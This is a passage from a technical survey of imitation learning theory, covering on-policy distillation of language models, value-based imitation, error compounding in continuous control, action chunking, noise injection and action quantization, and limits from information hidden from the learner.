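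A learner that can propose an answer and ask how likely the expert is to give it does far better. The expert gives the correct longer answer with probability 1% and never gives the other, so one query per question is enough. The two learners do get different kinds of information, though. If each recording included the expert's probabilities for all three answers, the recordings would also be enough to identify the correct longer answer. But with long texts, probabilities recorded along the expert's response do not show how the expert would have continued a response that began differently.

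Asking the expert helps only if the expert's preferences are a good guide to reward *within the student's class*. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, each action is a point $(x, y)$ in the plane and earns a reward whenever $y \ge 0$. The expert's actions scatter around $(-2, 2)$ with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. A student whose actions must center on $x = 0$ but may have any height settles at $(0, 2)$ and earns the reward 97.7% of the time. A student whose center must lie on the diagonal $y = x$ settles at $(0, 0)$ and earns it only 50% of the time, although a center farther up the diagonal would have earned it almost always. Behavior cloning with unlimited data would settle at the same two points, since the KL divergence between such distributions is the same in both directions. Interaction therefore makes no difference in this example, and the student's reward depends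 on whether its limitations affect $y$.

### Fine-tuning and on-policy distillation with clean experts

To test the role of realizability, Zhang and colleagues trained language models on three tasks: Countdown, which requires combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target; GSM8K; and DeepScaleR, a collection of harder math problems. For each task, they improved a base model by reinforcement learning and used the result as the expert for a student that started as a fresh copy of the same base model. This guaranteed that the student could represent the expert.

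| Task | Base model | Data from outside the student's class |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Ground-truth solutions |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B, after fine-tuning on reasoning examples | Responses by DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which solves over 95% of the problems |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None |

When the learner could represent the expert (the realizable case), supervised fine-tuning matched the expert's accuracy on all three tasks. On-policy distillation was no more accurate and no faster to train. This agrees with the log-loss guarantee for the realizable case, which leaves little room for interaction to help in the worst case.

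With the outside data, fine-tuning fell well short of the expert and did more damage to the student's other abilities. In the GSM8K experiments, the student's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by more than 2 points, compared with at most 0.5 points when it learned from the realizable expert. On Countdown, it generalized much worse to numbers larger than those in training. These results suggest that both problems, which are commonly attributed to fine-tuning on recorded text, often come more from the source of the text than from the method.

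However, none of these runs used on-policy distillation with the outside experts. They show that fine-tuning gets worse when the expert lies outside the class, but not that interaction would have done better. The experts also differed in how close they were to the student's starting point. A model trained by reinforcement learning from that starting point produces text to which the student already assigns fairly high probability, so the student needs to change less. The effects of realizability and closeness are therefore hard to separate in this design.

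The GSM8K experiment in the previous section is closer to the missing comparison, because the student is much smaller than its teacher and interactive methods clearly beat behavior cloning. But the teacher's errors may account for part of the difference.

Zhang and colleagues ran on-policy distillation on a student with 1.5 billion parameters, using two larger teachers. The student initially solved 25.0% of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. It solved 32.8% after distillation from Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, but only 27.1% after distillation from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. To explain the difference, they saved 162 versions of the student during training and compared each teacher's ratings of these versions with their actual scores. Skywork's ratings agreed better with the scores. This fits the example of the points in the plane, but the check uses the true scores,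 so nobody could use it to choose a teacher for a task without a known reward.

### Learning values instead of actions

A learner that aims to earn the expert's reward, rather than reproduce its habits, might do better to model the reward. Joshi and colleagues do this for single decisions in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, using the marking schemes described in the previous section. Suppose ten questions have two acceptable answers each. One marking scheme describes all the acceptable answers, but $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different deterministic experts always answer acceptably, and a policy class must include every one of their policies to be sure of containing the expert's. Conversely, a policy class that contains an optimal expert's policy can always be converted into a class of marking schemes that is no larger, because the learner can turn each policy into a scheme that accepts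 exactly the answers the policy might give.

With longer episodes, the natural counterpart of a marking scheme is a value function. The expert's value function, $Q_t^*(s,a)$, is the one from the definition of recoverability, in which the expert makes all decisions after action $a$. Let $Q_t^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the same quantity when policy $\pi$ makes the later decisions, and write $Q_t(s, \pi)$ for the average of $Q_t(s, a)$ over the actions that $\pi$ would choose. The suboptimality of $\pi$ can then be written in two ways:

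$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} Q_t^{\pi}(s_t, \pi^*) - Q_t^{\pi}(s_t, \pi)\right] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} Q_t^{*}(s_t, \pi^*) - Q_t^{*}(s_t, \pi)\right].$$

A learner without interaction can only work with the middle expression, which uses states that the expert visits. The recordings contain these states, but the expression also requires the value function of the learner's policy. The right-hand expression requires the expert's value function, which stays fixed, but it uses states that the learner visits.

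Moulin, Neu and Viano build an algorithm on it in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025). SPOIL (saddle-point offline imitation learning) starts with a policy that acts uniformly at random and repeats two updates.

1. From a given class, choose the value function $Q$ that rates the expert's recorded actions furthest above the learner's own choices in the same states.
2. Change the learner's policy by multiplying the probability of each action by $e^{\eta Q(s,a)}$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the change, and rescaling.

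The algorithm returns the policy from a randomly chosen round. If the class contains the learner's true value function, and no function in the class rates the expert much higher than the learner, the learner's loss must be small.

The guarantee holds however complicated the expert is, but it requires an environment in which the value function of every policy belongs to the class. If these functions are all linear combinations of $d$ known features, the number of recordings needed for a loss of $\varepsilon$ grows like $d/\varepsilon^2$. For general classes it grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the loss can take sixteen times as much data. In both cases the number also grows with a high power of the episode length.

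Moulin and colleagues tested SPOIL in a simulated environment with 500 states, 1,000 actions and only seven features. SPOIL imitated a simple expert and a neural-network expert about equally well. Behavior cloning struggled to imitate the neural network, even though its policy class contained that expert. The researchers chose an environment much simpler than the policy class, and they expect behavior cloning to do better when the policy class is the simpler of the two. On three standard control tasks, SPOIL beat behavior cloning and performed about as well as IQ-Learn, an established value-based method. The comparison used the best policy each algorithm found, which a learner without rewards or interaction could not identify.

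### When the learner knows only the expert's values

The assumption behind SPOIL is strong because the learner's policy changes in every round, and the class must contain the value function of each version. A class that only has to contain the expert's value function would be much easier to find, but Viano and colleagues prove that such a class is not enough for a learner without interaction.

A problem with three states shows why. From the starting state, an expert can go left or right, and it earns a reward of 1 either way because it knows what to do in both places. It always goes left. In the right-hand state, one of two actions is correct, and the learner has a candidate value function for each possibility. The two candidates agree everywhere else, and the recordings never show the right-hand state. A learner that chooses actions only by their value rates left and right equally, so it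 goes right half the time. There it has to guess, and it is wrong half the time, so its loss is 1/4 no matter how many recordings it has.

Copying the expert's choice to go left solves this version immediately, but it takes many recordings when there are many starting states and a different, arbitrary action leads to the familiar side in each. The learner then has to see the expert's choice in nearly all of them. For problems with $X$ states and only two decisions, Viano and colleagues show that any algorithm may need order $X/\varepsilon$ recordings, even when the class contains just two value functions. If the learner can query the expert, it can visit the unfamiliar state once, obtain the expert's action there, and choose either side from then on. The difficulty also disappears if the expert's path covers the relevant states well enough, though Viano and colleagues do not consider this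 condition easy to satisfy in practice.

Their interactive algorithm, OVI, uses the right-hand side of the equation above. It learns the rule for the first step, runs that rule to reach second states, queries the expert there, learns the second rule, and so on. Within each step it alternates between updates similar to SPOIL's. The number of queries depends on the size of the value class, not the size of any policy class.

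The worst-case number of queries is still large. An improved variant needs about $H^3 R^2 \log|\mathcal{Q}|/\varepsilon^2$ queries, where $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the value class. For a pass-or-fail task with 100 steps and a permitted loss of 0.1, this is $10^8 \log|\mathcal{Q}|$. Behavior cloning with a realizable, deterministic expert needs on the order of $10 \log|\Pi|$ recordings, or $1{,}000 \log|\Pi|$ labeled decisions. By these bounds, learning values takes less data only when the expert's policy is vastly harder to describe than its values.

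The experiments are more encouraging. Viano and colleagues trained experts with two hidden layers of 64 neurons in four simulated control tasks. The learners also had two hidden layers, but with 2 to 64 neurons in each. Behavior cloning and SPOIL received 10 recordings, while DAgger and OVI had 10 rounds of queries. Each result is an average over 50 runs. Behavior cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks with 64 neurons per layer, but got worse as the networks shrank. OVI did best across the range and still performed well with two neurons per layer. SPOIL generally deteriorated faster than OVI.

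Neither interaction nor value functions alone can explain the result, since DAgger also queries the expert and SPOIL also uses value functions. The combination seems to matter, as the theory predicts. In a separate artificial task, OVI's loss fell much faster than DAgger's, but its distance from the expert's distribution of episodes did not shrink, so it was earning the expert's reward by behaving differently. However, network width is only a proxy for what a learner can represent. The experiment did not establish that the small networks could represent the expert's values, and it used a simplified version of OVI with one rule for all steps.

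For language models, a value function would rate partial responses. Joshi and colleagues' method has to find the best complete response under its current marking schemes. Enumeration is infeasible because 50,000 tokens and 100 positions give $50{,}000^{100}$ possible responses. OVI only needs to choose among tokens at each position. Viano and colleagues leave open whether OVI works in practice for distilling language models.

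### Where on-policy distillation fails

On-policy distillation usually minimizes the reverse KL (from student to teacher) on the student's own text, which lets a small student concentrate on the teacher behaviors it can reproduce. But Liu and colleagues prove, using an example with two policies and two steps, that the common way of optimizing this objective can get stuck on a bad student.

Suppose a good student reaches a certain state in one episode out of 1,000 and has a divergence of 100 from the teacher there. A bad student reaches it in every episode and has a divergence of 20. Counting only this state, their average divergences on their own text are 0.1 and 20. If training starts with the bad student, all the text collected passes through this state, where the good student's divergence is five times larger. Choosing the candidate that does best on that text keeps the bad student, and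 further rounds produce more of the same text. Liu and colleagues correct this by giving less weight to states that a candidate would rarely reach itself, so the good student's 100 would count as 0.1.

They also find that reverse-KL training does not require text written by the student. If the teacher's full probabilities are available at every position, training on recorded teacher text gives the same optimal guarantee as training on student text. If only the probability of the token actually written is available, student text can be the worse source, because a low probability for a student's token does not show which token the teacher would have written instead.

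This is consistent with the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues, in which recordings were nearly useless, because the two results have different aims. In the ten-question example, suppose the expert gives the wrong longer answer with probability 0.01% instead of zero, so that all divergences are finite. A student that always gives the correct longer answer has a reverse KL of $\log 100 = 4.6$, and one that always gives the wrong longer answer has 9.2. The guarantees of Liu and colleagues allow a multiple of the best student's divergence, and here that multiple is large enough to permit either student. When even the best student is far from the expert, a divergence within a constant factor of the best student's guarantees little about reward.

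Other failures would occur even with a student of unlimited capacity, because the objective has a poor optimum. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, study a student that learns from several teachers, one of which may represent the student's own starting policy. Minimizing the forward KL, as fine-tuning does, leads to a weighted average of the teachers' probabilities, while minimizing the reverse KL leads to a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them.

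Suppose a question has ten possible answers, one of which is correct. An expert with weight 0.9 gives the correct answer a probability of 99%, and a second teacher has weight 0.1. Both teachers spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong answers. The table shows the probability of the correct answer under each target.

| Second teacher's probability for the correct answer | Forward-KL target | Reverse-KL target |
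|---|---|---|
| 10% (uniform guessing) | 90% | 98% |
| $10^{-10}$ | 89% | 86% |
| $10^{-30}$ | 89% | 6% |

On-policy distillation often preserves a student's earlier abilities better than fine-tuning does. This may be because a teacher with no knowledge of a subject does little harm, as the top row shows. The bottom row shows the corresponding weakness, that a teacher with little weight can still rule out a correct answer by giving it a probability near zero. Such probabilities arise easily in long responses, where the probabilities of many tokens multiply.

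Sequence length can cause trouble even without a misleading teacher. Di and colleagues describe an expert that starts correctly 99% of the time and then continues predictably, but continues at random after a wrong start. The other teacher, again with weight 0.1, always chooses at random between the two available tokens. The geometric mean shifts probability toward starts that have many moderately likely continuations and away from those with a few very likely ones. At 40 tokens, the probability of the correct start is down to about 85%, and from 68 tokens on, the wrong start is more likely. Under the forward-KL target, the correct start has a probability of 94% at any length.

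These calculations describe ideal targets, and a real training run may stop far from them. Still, they resemble problems that Di and colleagues collect from other experiments. Ma and colleagues (2026) saw a student get worse when it learned from a stronger teacher with a very different style. Li and colleagues (2026) found that some fine-tuning on the teacher's own responses beforehand reduced such mismatches, so recordings and interaction may work best in sequence. Ziheng and colleagues (2026) found that teachers were less able to reach a correct answer from longer beginnings written by the student. The task becomes less recoverable as the response goes on, and the teacher's advice becomes less useful where the student has strayed furthest. Cutting the student's responses short made training more stable.

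## Continuous actions and physical control

Most guarantees for behavior cloning so far depend on how often the learner takes exactly the expert's action. A program that chooses words or chess moves can often match the expert exactly. But a steering angle is a real number, and under the discrete theory, predicting 4.12 degrees is a mistake if the expert chose 4.13. An error this small may stay harmless, depending on the physics of the system and on how the learner reacts once it is slightly off course.

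### Why the discrete bounds do not carry over

Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task that has a single input between 0 and 1. The expert's action changes gradually with the input, and the learner sees $n$ exact examples. The learner's typical error can shrink like $1/n$, but in the worst case its expected 0-1 loss is 1 for every $n$, because its action still differs at least slightly from the expert's at almost every input.

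Total variation and Hellinger distance have the same defect. Two deterministic policies whose actions always differ by a thousandth of a degree never produce the same episode, so their total variation distance is 1 and their squared Hellinger distance is 2, the largest possible values. The horizon-free bound of Foster and colleagues then allows a loss of $8R$, even though the total reward in an episode is at most $R$.

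A useful bound has to account for the size of the error. Suppose that changing one action by one unit changes the total cost of the rest of the episode by at most $L$ when the learner chooses all later actions. Then the learner's excess cost is at most $L$ times the sum of the distances between its actions and the expert's on the expert's states. But $L$ depends on how the learner's policy responds to a deviation, and it can grow exponentially with the horizon.

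### Open-loop and closed-loop stability

Control theorists describe how a system treats small deviations by its stability. Write the dynamics as $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$, with state $x$ and action $u$, and compare two runs that start in slightly different states and receive slightly different actions. The system is exponentially incrementally stable if there are constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho < 1$ such that always

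$$\|x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\| \;\le\; C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1 - x'_1\| \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\,\|u_k - u'_k\|.$$

The effect of any past difference therefore shrinks by a constant factor per step, though it may first grow by up to a factor of $C$.

If the inequality holds for actions fixed in advance, the system is open-loop stable. A typical example is an arm whose motors pull it to each commanded position. The policy and the system together are closed-loop stable if the inequality holds when the policy chooses each action from the observed state and $u$ stands for disturbances added to that action. A car on a road is closed-loop stable with a competent driver, but it is not open-loop stable, because with the wheel held fixed a small error in heading takes it further and further from its lane.

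A deviation of 0.001 that grows by 10% a step reaches $0.001 \times 1.1^{100}$, or about 14, after 100 steps. If it shrinks by 10% a step, it falls to about 0.00000003. Even if the learner adds a new error of 0.001 at every step, the total deviation in the shrinking case never exceeds 0.01. In the growing case, greater accuracy helps little, since reducing the initial error to a tenth delays the same deviation by only about 24 steps.

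### Two systems that look the same in the recordings

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a learner can fail exponentially even when the system is open-loop stable and the expert keeps it closed-loop stable. Their proof uses a pair of systems with two state coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and two action coordinates, $u$ and $v$. The following numbers come from one choice of their parameter.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
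|---|---|---|
| Next $x$ | $1.4x + 0.6y + u$ | $-0.9x + 0.6y + u$ |
| Next $y$ | $-0.6x + 0.2y + v$ | $0.2y + v$ |
| Expert's $u$ | $-1.4x - 0.6y$ | $0.9x - 0.6y$ |
| Expert's $v$ | $0.6x$ | $0$ |

Without control, both systems eventually return to rest. In system 1, $x$ would grow by 40% a step on its own, but it pushes $y$ down, and $y$ then pulls $x$ back. Each expert brings $x$ to zero in one step.

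Now suppose that every recording starts with $x = 0$. Both experts then choose $u = -0.6y$ and $v = 0$, and both systems respond identically, so the learner cannot tell from any number of recordings which system it is in. It can copy $u = -0.6y$, but it has to guess how to respond when $x$ is not zero. If it uses $u = ax - 0.6y$ for some number $a$, the next $x$ is $(1.4 + a)x$ in system 1 and $(-0.9 + a)x$ in system 2. The copied term $-0.6y$ cancels the effect of $y$ that kept $x$ under control in system 1.

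The deviation shrinks in system 1 only if $a$ is between $-2.4$ and $-0.4$, and in system 2 only if $a$ is between $-0.1$ and $1.9$, so no value of $a$ shrinks it in both. Either expert's rule makes a deviation more than double at every step in the other system. With the best compromise, $a = -0.25$, the deviation grows by 15% a step in both systems, so a deviation of 0.001 reaches about 1 after 50 steps. Choosing no action would be safe in both systems, but the learner would then fail to reproduce $u = -0.6y$, and more data would not reduce that error.

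The full construction causes the learner's initial drift from $x = 0$ by starting half the episodes in another region. There, the expert's action is a complicated smooth function of the state and leads exactly to the point of rest. The learner can only estimate this function, so it arrives with a small error in $x$.

The resulting theorem applies to "simple" policies, whose average action is a smooth function of the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. Smoothness matters because any smooth policy looks like a linear rule close to the point of rest, and so has some value of $a$. Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the order of error that a good learner can reach on the expert's states with $n$ recordings. For every algorithm that outputs simple policies, some problem in the family has an excess cost of at least order

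$$\min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\},$$

where $L$ now limits how steeply the policy's average action changes with the state, and $M$ limits how quickly that slope changes. If $\varepsilon_n$ falls like $1/n$, making an episode 100 steps longer requires about 130 times as many recordings to keep this bound at the same level. The training method makes no difference. The theorem covers inverse reinforcement learning without interaction, and even offline reinforcement learning with a known cost.

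A learner that knew the dynamics could avoid the problem by considering only policies that stabilize the true system, although the search might take too long to be practical.

### Unstable systems and well-spread recordings

If the system may be open-loop unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a separate lower bound of order $\min\{2^H \varepsilon_n, 1\}$ for every algorithm that learns from the expert's recordings. The bound holds even if the learner's policy is random, discontinuous or history-dependent, and even though the expert keeps the system stable. An error of one in a million can grow to order 1 in 20 steps. The construction needs more state coordinates as episodes get longer, about 43 for 100 steps.

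Their positive result assumes that the expert's recorded states at each step after the first are spread smoothly over a region instead of lying on a thin line such as $x = 0$. If the expert's closed loop is also stable and both policies are smooth, behavior cloning with a small enough training error has an excess cost that grows only linearly with $H$, apart from a term for states near the edge of the region. The system need not be open-loop stable. This works because a smooth policy that matches the expert throughout a small neighborhood must also match how the expert responds to deviations. In the two-system example, a single recorded state with $x = 0.01$ and $y = 0$ would show whether the expert responds with $u = -0.014$ or $u = 0.009$.

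### More complicated policies

In the open-loop stable case, a learner may escape the lower bound by using a policy that is not simple. Simchowitz and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the next $x$ is either $1.1x + u$ or $-1.1x + u$, and the learner does not know which. Any smooth deterministic rule fails in one of the two cases. But a policy that alternates between $u = -1.1x$ and $u = 1.1x$ reaches zero within two steps, because each action is right in one of the cases. A policy that chooses between them at random also reaches zero, usually after a few steps. It has a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing wrong ten times in a row, which makes the deviation about 2,700 times larger than at the start.

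Diffusion policies generate an action by starting from random noise and refining it in several stages. The usual argument for them is that they can represent experts who solve a task in several ways. The lower bound suggests that this flexibility could help even when the expert always does the same thing, which may be another reason diffusion policies succeed.

Simchowitz and colleagues tested several learners on a four-coordinate version of their construction, with 8,192 recordings and episodes of up to 32 steps. They scored each learner by its largest deviation in the direction where the expert stays at zero. Plain behavior cloning with squared error did badly, and its deviation rose during training while its validation loss fell. A diffusion policy that chose one action at a time did better. Diffusion policies that committed to 4 or 8 actions at a time did better still, and their deviation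 did not grow exponentially.

Random actions outperformed every learned policy over longer episodes. They caused larger deviations at first, but the system was stable, so the deviations did not accumulate. Random actions do not imitate the expert, and the test system was built to be difficult, but the result confirms that the learner's own feedback makes deviations grow.

### Executing several actions before looking again

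A policy that uses action chunking observes the state once, predicts the next $\ell$ actions, and executes them without using new observations. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that this can prevent exponential error if the system is open-loop stable, even though the policy does not respond to errors that develop during those actions.

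During a chunk, the learner's actions do not depend on the current state, so they cannot amplify a deviation, and the system shrinks it. When the learner plans the next chunk, its response can multiply the remaining deviation by some factor. The chunk only has to be long enough for the deviation to shrink by more than that factor. If deviations shrink by 10% a step and planning can multiply them by 5, a chunk of 16 steps is enough, since $5 \times 0.9^{16}$ is 0.93. If planning can multiply them by 10, the chunk needs 22 steps. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the factor.

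With long enough chunks, the squared error over a whole episode is at most a constant times the squared error on the recordings, and the constant does not depend on the horizon. The proof treats the chunked policy as if it planned with an internal model of the dynamics. This model may be inaccurate, but the policy must be stable in it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training does not explicitly enforce this structural assumption.

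To test the theory, they trained learners to copy a deterministic network on a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. Executing somewhat longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply, while predicting more actions without executing them helped much less. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that lacks open-loop stability, chunking severely hurt performance. Both results match the theory. In the arm task, the learner commands gripper positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them, so the system the learner controls is stable.

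### Adding noise while the expert demonstrates

For systems that are not open-loop stable, Zhang and colleagues change the recordings instead.

1. The expert performs some episodes normally.
2. In the others, the software adds a small random disturbance to every action before executing it.
3. The dataset records the action the expert intended, without the disturbance.
4. The learner trains on both kinds of episode by ordinary behavior cloning.

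The disturbed episodes show how the expert corrects small deviations. Their states need not cover every direction, because the learner's errors, like the disturbances, affect the state through actions and so push the system in much the same directions. The recordings best cover the directions in which a disturbance grows most, and the learner can be less accurate in the others.

Steps 1 and 3 both matter. Recording the disturbed actions would give the learner noisy labels, which was catastrophic on HalfCheetah when the disturbances were large. Disturbing every episode would make the states drift away from the normal path, and Zhang and colleagues give an example where some error then remains however much data the learner has. With an equal mix of disturbed and undisturbed episodes, a stable expert, and smooth dynamics and policies, the squared error over an episode is at most of order $H/\sigma^2$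 times the squared error on the recordings, where $\sigma$ is the size of the disturbance. This holds if $\sigma$ is not too large for the curvature of the system.

On simulated running robots, the method performed about as well as DAgger and DART, an earlier method that adjusts the noise to the learner's errors over several rounds. Noise injection needs only one round and never runs the learner's policy during collection. The lower bound for unstable systems does not contradict this result, because the bound assumes recordings of an undisturbed expert. However, disturbing a person during a delicate task may not be practical, and the method cannot improve existing recordings.

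### Rounding actions to a finite set

Another approach is to make the actions discrete. If a steering command lies between $-1$ and $1$, the designer can divide this range into 256 equal bins and use the log loss to train the learner to predict the bin, as a language model predicts a word. The learner can then match the expert's bin exactly, and the discrete theory applies to predicting the bin. But executing the center of the bin introduces a rounding error $\varepsilon_q$ of up to 0.004 that more data cannot remove.

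*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* proves that this error need not grow exponentially. The main result for stochastic experts assumes that the effects of action differences fade quickly, as in an open-loop stable system, and that each policy's action probabilities change gradually with the state. With high probability, the loss is then at most of order

$$H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}} + H^2\varepsilon_q.$$

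Under these assumptions, rounding moves the learner's states away from the expert's by a small amount proportional to $\varepsilon_q$. In these nearby states, the learner usually picks the same bin it would have picked on the expert's path. The probability that it picks a different bin at some point is of order $H\varepsilon_q$, and doing so can reduce the total reward by up to $H$ units. With 100 steps and constants set to 1, the rounding term is 39 units for 256 bins and 2.4 units for 4,096 bins.

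A deterministic policy cannot satisfy the smoothness condition unless its action is locally constant, because it jumps from one bin to the next. For deterministic experts, the paper therefore uses a weaker condition that allows jumps of about one bin. Equal bins can satisfy this condition if the expert's action changes slowly enough with the state, but a learned set of representative actions may not. The paper constructs a case where a learned set has a tiny average rounding error on the expert's data, but the policy loses a constant fraction of the reward when it is run, because slight deviations lead to states where the rounding is poor.

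A variant avoids the smoothness condition by also learning a model of the dynamics from the recordings. The learner simulates an episode from the starting state and executes the resulting actions without observing the real states, much like one very long chunk. This reduces the rounding term to order $H\varepsilon_q$, which matches the paper's lower bound, but the learner's model class must contain the true dynamics, expressed in terms of the rounded actions.

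| Remedy | Main assumptions | Changes how the data are collected |
|---|---|---|
| Action chunking | Open-loop stability | No |
| Noise during demonstrations | Stable expert, smooth dynamics and policies | Yes |
| Binned actions | Open-loop stability, policies that change gradually with the state | No |
| Binned actions with a learned model | Open-loop stability, accurate model class | No |

Only noise injection relaxes the no-interaction setting. The learner still receives a fixed dataset and makes no queries, but someone has to influence the expert's episodes before recording them.

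### Rewards that swing while the training loss stays flat

The amplification of small errors also affects training. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, cloned a deterministic expert in Walker2d, the simulated walking task. To make the problem as easy as they could, they used 1,000 recordings of 1,000 steps and a learner able to represent the expert. The loss on held-out data fell smoothly, but the reward fluctuated sharply, sometimes from one update of the network's weights to the next.

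Each update uses a small random batch of data, so it moves the weights slightly in a random direction. This hardly changes any single prediction, but over 1,000 steps the feedback between policy and environment can amplify the change enough to cause a fall. When Block and colleagues moved the weights of a good policy in small increments along two such directions, the loss changed smoothly while the reward jumped up and down.

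The swings persisted when every update used fresh recordings, so a shortage of data was not the cause. Larger networks, different architectures and standard regularization did not stop them. Much larger batches and rapidly shrinking updates stopped the swings but slowed training. The effective remedy that added the least computation was to keep a running average of the weights, with recent versions having more influence than old ones, and to use the averaged network as the policy.

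A learner without interaction can do this too. Otherwise, it would have to choose among saved versions of the network by held-out loss. That loss does not distinguish good versions from bad ones here, as in the squared-error test by Foster and colleagues.

### Tests on robot tasks

Chunking clearly helps real robots, but stability may not be the main reason. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. It also tests a policy that picks the delay at random at each step. The table gives the percentage success rates in simulation, using the best chunk length or delay for each task.

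| Tasks | Newest observation, one action | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 (10 tasks) | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

They then ran three tasks on a real Franka arm, such as taking bread out of a toaster. For each task, they used 50 human demonstrations and tested each policy 50 times. The pattern was similar. Acting on the newest observation did far worse than chunking, a fixed delay closed part of the gap, and random delays did as well as chunking or better.

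Lazzati and colleagues identify several causes. People often pause, for instance to check their grip on a drawer handle, and the present state alone doesn't show a policy how long the pause has lasted. The learner had also accumulated less error at the time of an older observation. And a network that learns to predict the same action from several earlier moments behaves somewhat like a group of networks whose errors partly cancel.

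Their theorem supports the point about older observations for deterministic systems in which deviations need not shrink. Error can grow like $2^H$ for a policy that uses the current state, while chunks or delays of $k$ steps reduce the bound to order $(k+1)^{H/k}$ times the training error. For $H = 100$ and $k = 10$, the bound is still about 26 billion times the training error, so the theorem explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

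These findings are compatible with the lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues, since a delayed policy is not simple either. They show that a learner can get most of the benefit of chunking without committing to a whole chunk. At control rates of 50 to 60 actions a second, though, single-action delays no longer matched chunking. The pauses cannot explain the tool-hanging results of Zhang and colleagues, because the expert in that work was a network that responded only to the current state.

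Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested the stability assumption on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal disturbed one action, replayed the following actions unchanged, and measured whether the deviation grew or shrank. Over 24 steps, it clearly shrank in at most 5.5% of the states in any task and clearly grew in 3% to 31%, depending on the task. In the rest, the trend was too weak or too uncertain to classify. Over 8 steps, the deviation clearly grew in 40% to 85% of states, because deviations typically grew quickly and then leveled off.

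The theory's constant $C$ allows for the early growth. But the deviations do not shrink later, which is harder to reconcile with the assumption that they fade quickly. If deviations mostly persist without growing, chunking could still help by keeping the learner from amplifying them, but errors from successive chunks might add up.

Goyal also let the learned policy choose a new action at every step after the disturbance. This often stopped the deviation from clearly growing but rarely made it shrink. Goyal's single-task policies had learned from undisturbed demonstrations, which contain few examples of correcting a deviation. Goyal recommends adding disturbances during training but did not test whether this improves recovery.

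## Experts who see more than the learner, and environments that change

Most of the theory so far assumes that the learner sees everything the expert sees and acts in the environment where the expert made the recordings. When either assumption fails, the learner can perform much worse than the expert even with unlimited recordings. A larger network helps when a student is too small to match its teacher, but it does not help here because the missing information is not in the input.

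### A signal that the recordings omit

Suppose a worker sorts identical-looking parcels into a left or a right chute. A lamp is green for 70% of parcels and red for the rest. The worker sends the parcel left on green and right on red, and is always correct. A camera records the parcel and the chosen chute but not the lamp.

A learner that goes left with probability $q$ is correct with probability

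$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.$$

Behavior cloning with the log loss copies the recorded frequency, $q = 0.7$, and is correct 58% of the time. With the 0-1 loss, it always goes left and is correct 70% of the time. No policy can do better than 70% without seeing the lamp, so the learner loses at least 0.3 units per parcel, no matter how many recordings it has.

The learner that scores 58% matches the expert's distribution of recorded episodes exactly. In earlier sections, such a match guaranteed the expert's reward, but here the reward depends on the lamp, which the recordings leave out. Always going left scores higher, but the learner can't infer this from the recordings, because they would look the same if there were no lamp and the worker chose at random.

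Questioning the worker does not help either, because the answers also depend on the lamp. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove a general version of this limit for a student that minimizes the forward KL divergence from a better-informed teacher. The best student averages the teacher's probabilities over the hidden information, given what the student can see. The remaining divergence equals the conditional mutual information between the teacher's action and the hidden information, which measures how much one reveals about the other given what the student sees. For the parcels it is $0.7\log(1/0.7) + 0.3\log(1/0.3) \approx 0.61$.

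One study examined self-distillation, in which one language model is both student and teacher, but only the teacher sees a reference solution. A model with 1.7 billion parameters continued its own partial solutions with and without the reference solution in view. When the original attempt had ended in a wrong answer, 77% of continuations reached the right one with the reference solution, compared with 37% without it. When the attempt had ended correctly, 99% did so with it and 95% without it. The teacher's advantage was therefore largest where the student was least able to reproduce it. Training mostly on attempts with correct final answers improved scores by 3.2 to 3.8 points on average at three model sizes, while the gain from the usual method fell from 3.05 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.14 at 8 billion. But checking answers requires a form of reward, which a learner without interaction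 does not have.

A student may learn nothing even from a teacher that always succeeds. *PAST* (2026) gives an example in which a student writes $T$ random bits and succeeds only if they are all equal. The teacher sees the last bit of the student's finished response and predicts that bit at every position, so it always succeeds when it writes a response itself. But the student cannot see the last bit while it is writing, so from its position the teacher's prediction is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The student already chooses each bit with those probabilities, so training changes nothing. With ten bits, it succeeds once in 512 attempts on average, although repeating its own first bit would always work.

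### When imitation is possible despite hidden variables

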